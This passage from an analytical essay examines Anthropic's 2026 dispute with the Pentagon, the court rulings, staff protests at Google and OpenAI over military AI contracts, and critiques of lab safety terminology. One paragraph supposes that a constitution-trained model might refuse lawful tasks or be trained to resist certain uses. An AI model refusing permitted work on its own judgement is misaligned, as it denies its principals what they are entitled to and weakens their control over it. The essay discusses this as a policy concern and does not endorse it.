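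Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should be read in light of neighbouring words such as "sabotage", and so requires deliberate, deceptive subversion. Congress was worried about "nefarious actors", she wrote in a passage quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a computer industry association that had backed Anthropic in court. She also warned that in later negotiations, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

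Because the statutes differ, the majority could say it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first one. But the two courts disagreed about free speech. Lin found that the government was punishing criticism, whereas the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential. Michael's memo contains evidence for both views, since he complains in it about the terms and about the press. Lin's explanation seems to fit the orders of 27 February better, because they went far beyond what a change of vendor required. The majority's is more plausible for the narrower exclusion from Pentagon systems, which an agency might have wanted even if Amodei had published nothing.

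On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and no decision had appeared by 6 December.

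For now, a supplier that refuses an any-lawful-use clause risks losing the contract, and the Pentagon can also bar it from working on other companies' Pentagon contracts. Hegseth initially announced a broader ban on all business with defence contractors, but Lin's ruling against that still stands.

### The Pentagon's objection to a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. There is a serious argument behind the accusation. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off a programme's money or forbid it, but the public has no such control over a company's chief executive. On this view, a supplier's conscience should not decide whether the military may go ahead with a lawful use. The appeals court's majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals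 court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

A limit on one product isn't normally a veto, because the buyer can do the same thing with another product or with people, but it comes close to one when there is no substitute. In early 2026 there was hardly any substitute for Claude on classified networks, so the Pentagon's complaint was strongest when Anthropic had the most leverage. People who defend military sales because they bring influence should accept that a company that can make the Pentagon keep an unwanted rule has some say over operations.

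Anthropic answered that lawful uses can still be dangerous, because the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. The Pentagon could reply that Congress should then change the law. The company's position seems stronger on surveillance of Americans, because the voters who are supposed to hold the government to account would know little about a secret programme. Its narrower argument on autonomous weapons is that the developer knows better than the buyer how its model fails. That would justify a limit only until the model became reliable enough.

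The other part of the Pentagon's case is about trust, and even some critics of the designation took it seriously. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found serious legal problems with Hegseth and Trump's actions but accepted that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer also wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

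The way Anthropic trains Claude gives this worry some basis. The D.C. Circuit noted that the company trains the model to follow a constitution and respect values such as privacy and political freedom. A model trained this way might refuse a task that neither the law nor the contract forbids. A company that says certain uses would betray its founding purpose might also train its next model to resist them, openly and with good intentions. The Pentagon's own tests reduce this risk, but they can't cover every situation that might arise in a war.

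Distrust is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch, but it is a much weaker reason to stop the Department of Veterans Affairs from using Claude. Acting on distrust can also penalise honesty, because a vendor that states its limits in advance looks less reliable than one that trains its model the same way and says nothing.

### What Anthropic's position gained

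Anthropic's clearest gain was that its two limits stayed in force from 2024 until the Pentagon stopped using Claude. The limits bound a reluctant customer on paper for more than a year, though outsiders cannot tell whether they prevented anything. A lab that never sold to the Pentagon could not have had such a clause. But the limits applied only to Anthropic's own product and ended when the Pentagon stopped using it. Hegseth's rule that every AI contract must allow any lawful use outlasted them.

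OpenAI may have benefited from Anthropic's refusal. Days after signing its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI obtained an extra clause on domestic surveillance. Under the bargaining model, one reason may be that the Pentagon had fewer good alternatives to OpenAI with Claude on its way out, which strengthened OpenAI's position. Public criticism of the deal is another likely reason. The clause's opening words also tie it to existing law, so the Pentagon may have given up very little by accepting it.

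Trump had said that the government neither needed nor wanted Claude, but the Pentagon was still interested in a deal on 4 March, which suggests that it still valued the model. This gave Anthropic real leverage, but not enough to secure a contract. Hegseth had by then committed himself publicly, and accepting the red lines would have weakened the policy he had set for every other vendor.

Officials soon became interested in Anthropic again because of its new model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which was to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's order, Amodei had talks with senior White House officials that the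 company called "productive and constructive." Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

In one sense, Anthropic regained bargaining power. A better model gave it a larger advantage, and officials who had shunned the company came back. But finding and fixing holes in software requires neither autonomous killing nor mass surveillance of Americans, so the red lines barely restricted the government in this work, and even a small advantage would have been enough for a deal. The Mythos talks therefore show that the government wants the best model available, but not that it will accept limits it dislikes to get one. Five months later, it was still defending the designation in court.

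The talks are also weak evidence that supplying the military brings influence, because Anthropic's new leverage came from building Mythos. A lab with an equally strong model and no history of defence contracts would probably have got the same meetings.

Congress could achieve more than any of these deals, because a law would apply to the Pentagon whichever company's model it used. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In July the Arms Control Association reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). These rules were still some way from becoming law in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version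 of the bill but only the armed services committee had passed the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). That month the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include robust limits (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

It is uncertain how much credit Anthropic deserves for this. The dispute over an obscure question of contract wording made headlines because a company already inside the classified networks was willing to be thrown out of them. An outsider's press release would hardly have had the same effect. But lawmakers had their own reasons to act. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, and concern about autonomous weapons is much older than Claude. If a law results, Anthropic's refusal will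 probably have mattered more than its sales, although it couldn't have refused so publicly without having sold first.

### Bargaining together

Labs that insisted on the same limits would have much more bargaining power than any one of them alone. Suppose two labs have almost equally good models, so the Pentagon would lose only 5 units of value by switching from either lab to the other. It would lose 40 by switching to the best vendor that accepts whatever terms the Pentagon sets. If only one lab asks for conditions that would reduce its model's value to the Pentagon by 10, the Pentagon switches to the other lab. If both labs ask for them, the Pentagon accepts, because it would lose 10 by accepting and 40 by refusing.

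If the two labs acted together, the threat of punishment would also be less credible, because the Pentagon would lose 40 by banning both, compared with 5 by banning one.

A lab may do better by deserting the alliance, which means dropping the agreed limits to win all of the Pentagon's business. Suppose sharing that business is worth 10 to each lab and having all of it is worth 20. A lab that would lose only 5 by giving up the limits gets 15 if it deserts, so it does. A lab that would lose 25 gets −5, so it stays. An alliance of labs that all care a great deal about the limits could therefore hold, but one lab that cares little can break it if its model is good.

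In February 2026 OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban, so the Pentagon faced nothing like an alliance of suppliers. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, which might have ended the dispute, but those terms included the clause Anthropic had refused. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, and so many suppliers with such different products would find it hard to agree on common limits, let alone keep to them.

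American antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors on terms of sale, and a joint refusal to deal with one customer could easily lead to a lawsuit. Each lab can still announce its own limits and hope that others copy them, but then no lab has promised the others anything. The appeals court's ruling makes going first riskier, since the Pentagon can punish the first lab to refuse before a second has decided.

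Joint limits also raise an objection of principle. If it is troubling for one company to restrict what an elected government may lawfully do, it is more troubling for all the leading companies to do so together, because the government then cannot turn to another leading supplier. Labs can avoid most of this objection by jointly asking Congress for the limits they want, since elected representatives would make the final decision. Antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together.

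So far, companies have cooperated mostly to oppose the penalty against Anthropic. Industry Trade Associations (2026), a joint brief to the appeals court from four technology groups including CCIA, supported the company. The groups' members have an interest in the case whatever they think of killer drones, because a government that can blacklist one supplier for refusing a contract term can do the same to them. None of Anthropic's main rivals filed a brief in that court in its own name, though employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity.

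## Effects on staff and decisions inside the company

In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees backed Anthropic in court, although OpenAI had just accepted the clause that Anthropic refused and Google was negotiating with the Pentagon. Such disagreements between staff and employer bear on the case for selling because how careful a supplier is depends on the people who run it and work there. If defence work leads the most cautious of them to leave or stop objecting, the company may be less careful with its next contract.

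Supplying military and intelligence customers could affect a lab's staff and decisions in four ways. People who dislike military work may leave or never apply. The company may come to depend on the revenue. Secrecy may prevent safety staff from reviewing how customers use the product. Managers who have accepted one contract may find it easier to accept another that goes slightly further. Google has the longest public record of these pressures. It gave up a Pentagon project in 2018, promised not to build weapons, withdrew the promise and then signed a classified agreement.

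### Project Maven and Google's promise

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. The software was meant to flag things in the footage for a person to look at. In March 2018 the technology site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on the project. Google replied that its contract was only a test, covered unclassified images and was for "non-offensive uses only" (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

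Many employees did not accept that distinction, since software that interprets drone video could also improve drone strikes. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, they wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war" (The New York Times, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*). They asked him to cancel the work and to promise that Google would never build warfare technology. They also warned that Maven would "irreparably damage" the company's image (The Washington Times, 2018).

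The letter had about 3,100 signatures in early April. Digital Trends' *Google reportedly plans to end involvement with Project Maven* gives the eventual total as more than 4,000. A Google spokesman said most people had signed before the company had a chance to explain the project, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war*. About a dozen employees resigned. Some objected to the work itself and others to how management had treated the objectors. One told Gizmodo they were "less and less impressed" with the response to people's concerns.

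Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, and Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Because other suppliers largely replaced Google, the protest changed the company far more than it changed the Pentagon.

In 2018 Google published AI Principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, says the principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, also quotes a New York Times report from March 2026 that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because of Maven, fearing it might back out again. If agencies remember protests for that long,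 they have a reason to prefer companies whose staff don't protest.

### How Google returned to military work

When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, the agreement barred military and intelligence uses of its technology, according to Demis Hassabis, its chief executive at the time of the dispute. Turner quotes him in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. In 2018 DeepMind also pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

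On 4 February 2025 Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing Google's revised AI Principles, which no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance. He later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", and argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail. Google would now judge whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. Google gave up that kind of commitment when it chose to weigh each case. It may still turn down bad projects, but its staff can no longer point to a rule that it has broken.

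Google then returned to military work in steps. Managers told DeepMind staff in January 2026 that more Pentagon agreements were coming, and by March Google had agreed to supply AI agents for unclassified work, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026). In late April, more than 600 employees, including over 18 senior staff, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. Within days, Google signed a classified agreement for "any lawful purpose."

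The agreement's wording did little to reassure the objectors. It says that Google's models are "not intended for" mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly control, and that customers should not put them to either use. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said that this places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, added that Google must adjust its safety filters if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. He thought OpenAI's terms looked stronger, but warned that OpenAI had published less of its contract.

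| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Analysis of drone video, unclassified according to Google | General-purpose models on classified networks |
| Signatures | More than 4,000 | More than 600 before signing, about 1,000 by early May |
| Resignations | About a dozen | Several public ones |
| Position of rivals | Amazon and Microsoft took over | OpenAI and xAI had already signed |
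| Google's decision | Did not renew | Kept the agreement |

Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position. She said the company had also learned from the 2018 protests and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. She left years ago, so her account of the company since then is partly second-hand, but a current DeepMind researcher agreed that job cuts had made protest more difficult. The researcher added that many colleagues had never heard of the agreement. In a memo to staff, Google had said that it "proudly" works with the military but had not mentioned the agreement.

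The government's treatment of Anthropic probably mattered at least as much. In 2018 Google could give up Maven and lose only that contract, but by 2026 its managers had just seen the Pentagon try to cut Anthropic off from every company that did business with the military.

DeepMind's British staff sought more formal power by campaigning for a union, which would be the first at a frontier AI lab (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Stan (2026), in *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise*, put support at 98%. Gadget Review's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Contracts* explains that this was 98% of the Communication Workers Union's members at DeepMind, not of all staff. The campaign sought to represent more than 1,000 London staff. On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed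 to mediated talks (Alliance News, 2026, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*).

### Who leaves, and how much it matters

Turner left on 9 June, after months of trying to stop the agreement. He thought that progress in AI depended on a few people who are hard to replace, and that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons. Turner organised a petition to Dean with about 250 signatures, had lunch with him, and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body. Dean signed the court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google accepted the Pentagon's terms.

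Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because such a threat should have won at least one binding limit. This is plausible but far from certain. Under Hegseth's January rule on any-lawful-use clauses, Google might have been unable to offer Dean any limit without giving up the deal, even if it feared losing him.

Others left too. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, said his departure had become "unavoidable" and Google's management had lost its moral compass, according to Collins (2026) in *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who joined in 2023 and worked on routing power through electricity grids, stopped work the day after news of the agreement and resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she did not want to help build technology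 that makes it easier to "escalate the brutality of war". She also objected to Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel.

The Pentagon deal should not be blamed for all of DeepMind's troubles. Dean left in August, and Turner added a note praising him for honouring his pledge, but admitted that no public information connects the departure to the deal. Dean was founding a start-up with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in the same week. Google's next model was months late, and Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, attributed DeepMind's troubles largely to such problems.

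Even a few departures can change the internal debate if everyone who leaves is on the same side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 people in a department of 100 strongly oppose military work. Half of them resign, and one in ten of their 15 replacements shares their view. Replacing 15% of the staff has then cut the number of opponents from 30 to 16 or 17, so the next contract meets about half as much resistance.

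An objector has a reason to stay that resembles the careful supplier's own argument, which is that someone who minds less would take their place. Hassabis has made a version of this argument, telling his biographer that he wanted to be "at the table" when safety questions came up. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the classified agreement and got nothing binding, but concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Staying is easier to defend for people who can name something they have changed, or who have decided in advance what would make them leave.

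### OpenAI and Anthropic

Employees at Google and OpenAI also signed a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked both companies not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. It had just over 200 signatures on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). By 10 March it had nearly 900, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the number close to 1,000.

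Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that when the letter passed 450 signatures, almost 400 were from Google employees and only about half of all signatories had given their names. The anonymity of the rest suggests that many feared consequences at work, though some may have just wanted to avoid publicity.

The letter did not stop OpenAI's deal. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led the company's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her complaint is partly about procedure, so she might have stayed if OpenAI had taken longer to decide.

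OpenAI revised its terms within days, and Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic". Both staff and customers were objecting, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT, so we can't tell how much each group influenced the revision. Google faced much less public criticism two months later and made no visible concessions, which suggests that staff protests may work better when customers are angry about the same thing.

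Anthropic's staff had less to protest about, because their managers were already refusing. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake by threatening Anthropic* reported that Amodei faced "a lot of internal pressure to stand firm". If so, employees' views gave him a reason to keep refusing, in addition to his own convictions. In the bargaining model of the previous section, they made giving in worse for Anthropic.

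### People who never joined

Resignations and petitions reflect only the opinions of people a company has already hired. Someone who objects to building military technology may never apply to a lab that sells it, and so isn't counted. A lab with no protests may have persuaded its staff that the work is good, or it may have hired people who never objected to it.

This also makes the companies hard to compare. DeepMind hired for years while it had a promise against military use, so it probably attracted many people who cared about that promise. Anthropic's models have been available to defence agencies since November 2024, so anyone who joined later could have known. We would expect this difference alone to lead to more protest at Google than at Anthropic, whatever the merits of their contracts.

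Surveys can include people outside the companies, but the best-known ones are old. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues published a survey of 524 researchers who had presented work at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents were overwhelmingly opposed to colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of 160 AI professionals in the United States. Most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects, and they were more willing when the purpose was humanitarian.

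Those results fit the 2026 protests, whose joint letter focused on autonomous killing and mass surveillance and did not demand an end to all defence work. They also suggest why an any-lawful-use clause causes so much trouble, since one contract then covers both the logistics most researchers tolerate and the weapons they reject. But both surveys predate ChatGPT, and researchers' opinions may have shifted since the war in Ukraine, or since language models became useful to armies.

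### How much the money matters

Defence revenue is small for the large labs. In February Understanding AI cited a projection of $18 billion in revenue for Anthropic in 2026. If Anthropic earned half of its $200 million Pentagon award that year, that would be about 0.6% of its revenue. Google's award had the same ceiling, and its parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, so even the full $200 million in one year would have been less than 0.1% of Alphabet's revenue.

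These percentages leave out some sales, such as those through contractors like Palantir, and the Pentagon has not disclosed what it pays under the classified agreements of 2026. The true shares could be several times higher and still be modest. A company-wide percentage can also hide one department's dependence on military sales. A national security team's whole budget may come from Pentagon work, and the head of that team will be in the meeting when the company decides whether to refuse a request.

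The government's main financial hold over the labs is its power to damage their other business, as it did when it blacklisted Anthropic. Turner warned colleagues that Google was similarly exposed through its many other government contracts and the antitrust cases against it. Some of that exposure would exist even if Google sold nothing to the military, but having a defence contract makes a dispute over its terms more likely.

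A company depends much more on defence customers when it has no others. Eric Mann, an engineer who led teams at a defence AI start-up he does not name, describes an example in *The Gravity Problem*. He joined to work on cybersecurity and data analysis for the United States and its allies. Both products worked, he writes, but their benefits were spread thinly and hard to price, and the customer had far more money for finding and striking targets. The company eventually closed both product lines, and Mann trained his replacement and left.

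### Work that safety staff cannot see

The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April objected to all classified work, because harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Their argument applies even to a company with good intentions, because a safety team learns from failures and most of its members will not hear about those that happen on a classified network. Turner writes that Amodei still does not know what part Claude played, if any, in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

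Google stopped bidding for a drone project after an ethics review, which suggests that its reviewers can still reject work. They could reject this project because they knew what the product was for. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the company approves a general-purpose model once and the customer chooses the tasks later, so the reviewers have no particular use to reject.

To try to solve this, Turner proposed a review body under the chief scientist that would advise on contracts. Google's cloud division, which makes the sales, would hold two of its seven seats. The body could delay a deal by ten days at most. Managers could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose that they had, and they could not dissolve it without notice. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues looked at it, but the senior staff never gave Turner an answer.

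The design would make it embarrassing to ignore objections, which is probably the most an internal body can do. The body would still have trouble with secret work unless some members had clearance, as OpenAI says some of its safety researchers do. Google's staff also had the simpler problem of finding out that the agreement existed, which Turner learned from a group chat.

### From one contract to the next

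Mann's start-up moved gradually from defence towards attack, without anyone proposing the switch. Someone would ask whether a tool could cover a few more cases, and it usually could. Partners who were closer to weapons work brought their own priorities. In planning documents, "threat assessment" became "threat assessment with disposition recommendations", meaning advice on what to do about the threat. Each change seemed reasonable to the people making it, including Mann.

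His account of how such decisions feel from inside is believable, but it is one man's memory of a company that outsiders cannot identify. He also treats Anthropic's decision in February to drop a central pledge of its safety policy as a sign of the same pull. But that pledge was about halting the training of dangerous models, and commercial competition could explain the change even if the Pentagon had no influence on it.

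Google's move from unclassified to classified work looks more like what Mann describes. But the pressure from Hegseth's rule might have led Google to sign in April even without its earlier deals. Anthropic's offer to drop most of its restrictions looks like drift, but it still refused to give up the last two.

Mann advises deciding where to stop before the pressure starts, and building limits into the software so that someone has to remove them deliberately. Google's experience supports the second recommendation, because the company removed its written promise with a blog post after almost seven years.

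### What a company might gain

Defence work could also make a lab more careful. To get onto classified networks, a company has to pass security vetting and learn to protect its systems from foreign spies. If it protects all its models the same way, they will be harder to steal. The Pentagon's tests may also reveal faults that ordinary customers would miss, and former officials and cleared engineers can tell colleagues how an agency makes decisions. These benefits are plausible, but there is much less public evidence for them than for staff protests, perhaps because prevented thefts don't make the news.

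A public refusal may help with recruitment. Understanding AI reported that Anthropic's reputation for safety had already helped it hire leading researchers, and the support it received from rivals' employees suggests that its stand in February added to that reputation. Several senior Google researchers, including a co-leader of Gemini, left for competing labs in 2026, but Google's models were also falling behind, and any researcher who moved to OpenAI would have joined another Pentagon supplier. Comparing the share of job offers that candidates accepted at each lab before and after February, particularly for safety jobs, would provide better evidence.

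## Whether participation makes military AI more acceptable

A company's staff can get used to defence work one contract at a time, and rival companies, officials and the public may get used to it too. This is called normalization: a practice comes to seem ordinary, and people stop expecting anyone to justify it. Critics worry that a careful supplier speeds this up, because a practice looks more respectable when cautious people take part.

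If they are right, events should unfold in roughly this order:

1. A company with a reputation for care starts selling to the military. Companies that had held back should then follow.
2. Rivals and officials cite its example, so we should find statements in which they do.
3. Limits on use come to look like one vendor's odd demands. Officials should spend less time on whether a use is acceptable and more on why this vendor objects when others don't.
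4. The next limit becomes harder to hold, so later contracts should contain fewer or weaker limits.

Government pressure on every company at once could produce much the same pattern even if no careful lab had taken part. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know whether anyone used a careful lab's example and whether things would have moved more slowly without it.

### How the companies changed their rules

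| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removes "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses but keeps a ban on developing weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, as an exception to its usage policy |
| November 2024 | Meta | Exempts US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors from the ban on military use and espionage in the rules for its Llama models |
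| December 2024 | OpenAI | Agrees to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones |
| February 2025 | Google | Drops its promise not to build weapons |
| Late 2025 | Anthropic | Offers to drop most of its limits on Pentagon use, keeping two |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Accepts use "for all lawful purposes" on classified networks |
| April 2026 | Google | Accepts "any lawful" government purpose on classified networks |

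OpenAI and Anthropic, both known for caution, loosened their restrictions on military and intelligence use before Meta and Google did. The AI Now Institute treats OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use as the start of a wider turn towards defence among companies that had championed safety. Anthropic later loosened its limits further. Its exceptions of June 2024 kept the ban on malicious cyber operations, but by the time of the dispute its Pentagon policy allowed offensive ones.

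The dates fit a common cause at least as well. On 24 October 2024 President Biden told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. OpenAI published its statement on national security the same day, and the announcements from Meta and from Anthropic and Palantir followed within two weeks. The order did not create these deals, because companies can't negotiate them that quickly, but all three AI developers were responding to a government that plainly wanted to buy. Meta had a further reason, because Reuters had reported three days before its announcement that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama.

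Hegseth's January 2026 rule on any-lawful-use clauses explains the last two rows even if normalization played no part. In their explanations, the companies also refer much more to foreign adversaries than to each other.

### Who cites whom

Some statements rest on what other companies had done. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns. After Google signed its classified agreement, a spokesperson called selling access on industry-standard terms a "responsible approach", according to Fudan University's analysis *Drawing the Line* (2026). OpenAI and xAI had already signed by then, so Google's rivals had just helped set the standard it appealed to.

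OpenAI cited Anthropic directly, but to say that its own deal had more guardrails than Anthropic's. No company says in these statements that it began selling to the military because a careful lab had. Other companies' conduct gave Google a way to defend its decision, but may have had little to do with the decision itself.

Hegseth's remark also shows that officials can use any compliant vendor as an example, whether or not it is careful, though a careful one is probably more useful to them. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's two red lines but signed a deal anyway, which made Anthropic's refusal look more unreasonable than a deal with xAI alone would have.

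The prediction that limits will come to look like odd demands has the clearest support. Sanders and Schneier (2026) recalled in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that Hegseth derided Anthropic's conditions as "woke". They criticized the Pentagon's threats but accepted part of its reasoning, pointing out that tanks and hand grenades do not come with ethical guard rails and that the Pentagon can reasonably expect products to meet its needs.

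The comparison with hand grenades is a stronger objection to Amodei's limit on surveillance than to his limit on autonomous killing. Manufacturers do tell armies about a product's safe limits, such as how much weight a bridge can carry. Amodei gave a similar warning when he said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. His limit on surveillance was not a warning of this kind, because Claude might have done that job well.

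Project Maven shows how far officials' attitudes to military AI have moved, and why a careful supplier may not be to blame. In 2018 Google felt it had to describe its work on Maven as "non-offensive". In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a technology exhibition that American forces had used Maven for strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, and presented this as a success. Google's withdrawal from the project did not stop that change. Palantir, a willing military supplier, built much of the later system, and a war gave officials a reason to praise it. But Claude ran inside Maven during the war, so Anthropic took part as this use of AI became routine.

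### Khlaaf and West on what "safety" means

A careful lab might also change what officials accept as proof that a system is safe. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI labs have been substituting their own looser tests for the strict ones long used for weapons, aircraft and nuclear plants. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism".

Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Hiroshima bomb and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished the size of a risk, which engineers can estimate, from how much risk is acceptable, which the public in a democracy decides through its institutions. He thought a society that let technical experts make the second decision was behaving like an autocracy. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and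 a design target a thousand times lower.

Nobody has set comparable limits for AI, Khlaaf and West write, so the labs have filled the gap themselves. The labs justify fast adoption by pointing to a race with China and to speculative risks of extinction, although American engineers drew up the nuclear limits in the middle of a real arms race. The labs then describe their own checks in words borrowed from safety engineering:

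| Term | In safety engineering | As AI labs use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people, property or the environment in a particular setting | Making a model follow its intended goals, and keeping dangerous abilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one specified use | A basis for setting targets, or an argument that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" |
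| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Prompting a model to produce harmful answers, then adjusting its safeguards |
| Evaluation | Tests against the requirements of one job, as when regulators approve an aircraft design | General tests of ability, often unrelated to the military task |

This matters because officers responsible for managing risk may see a familiar term and assume the system has passed the test that term usually implies. The lower standard could then spread, since military and civilian safety rules influence each other. Khlaaf and West expect weak standards for AI in war would make it easier to use unreliable AI in policing, energy and border control.

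A scale they reproduce shows roughly how far apart the two approaches are. Engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The strictest grade covers failure rates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and the weakest covers rates between one in 100 and one in ten. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the best model gave unlawful military advice in 8% of scenarios, which would only just earn the weakest grade. The comparison is rough, because the scenarios were deliberately difficult and a person should review such advice before anyone acts on it.

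Khlaaf and West cite Task Force Lima as evidence that the Pentagon is adopting the labs' approach. The Pentagon set up the task force to work out how to evaluate generative AI. They say it tested general capabilities instead of building on traditional safety practice, and was then replaced by a new office for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are not recommended for operational use, so some officials were still applying the older standards. The AI Now Institute has gone further, saying there is a strong case for a moratorium on military AI until developers can provide enough assurance.

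If Khlaaf and West are right, a supplier with a reputation for safety can do harm that a reckless rival could not, because an official might accept Anthropic's word in place of a proper test but would be very unlikely to accept xAI's.

### How the labs could answer

The traditional tests require a specified job, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one until a customer assigns it. Anthropic could not have written a safety case for every way an analyst might use Claude, but the Pentagon can write one for each system it builds, and its directive on autonomous weapons already requires testing. The labs look for dangers that an engineer checking a targeting system would probably miss, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. On this view, the labs' checks add to the traditional tests. Khlaaf and West accept that combining the two can be constructive, but they object when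 one replaces the other.

Their evidence that this has happened is thin. Task Force Lima may have chosen its methods because they were quick, not because labs had redefined safety. The Pentagon also tested each new Claude model itself, though the public doesn't know what error rate in ranking targets the Pentagon would have considered too high.

The 2026 dispute fits Khlaaf and West's account badly in one respect. Amodei's warning about autonomous killing was the kind of judgement traditional safety engineers make, and the customer objected to it. Khlaaf and West could answer that a company executive was still deciding how much risk was acceptable, a decision Starr would have left to elected institutions. That is a fair objection, but it applies to Anthropic's red lines as much as to its sales.

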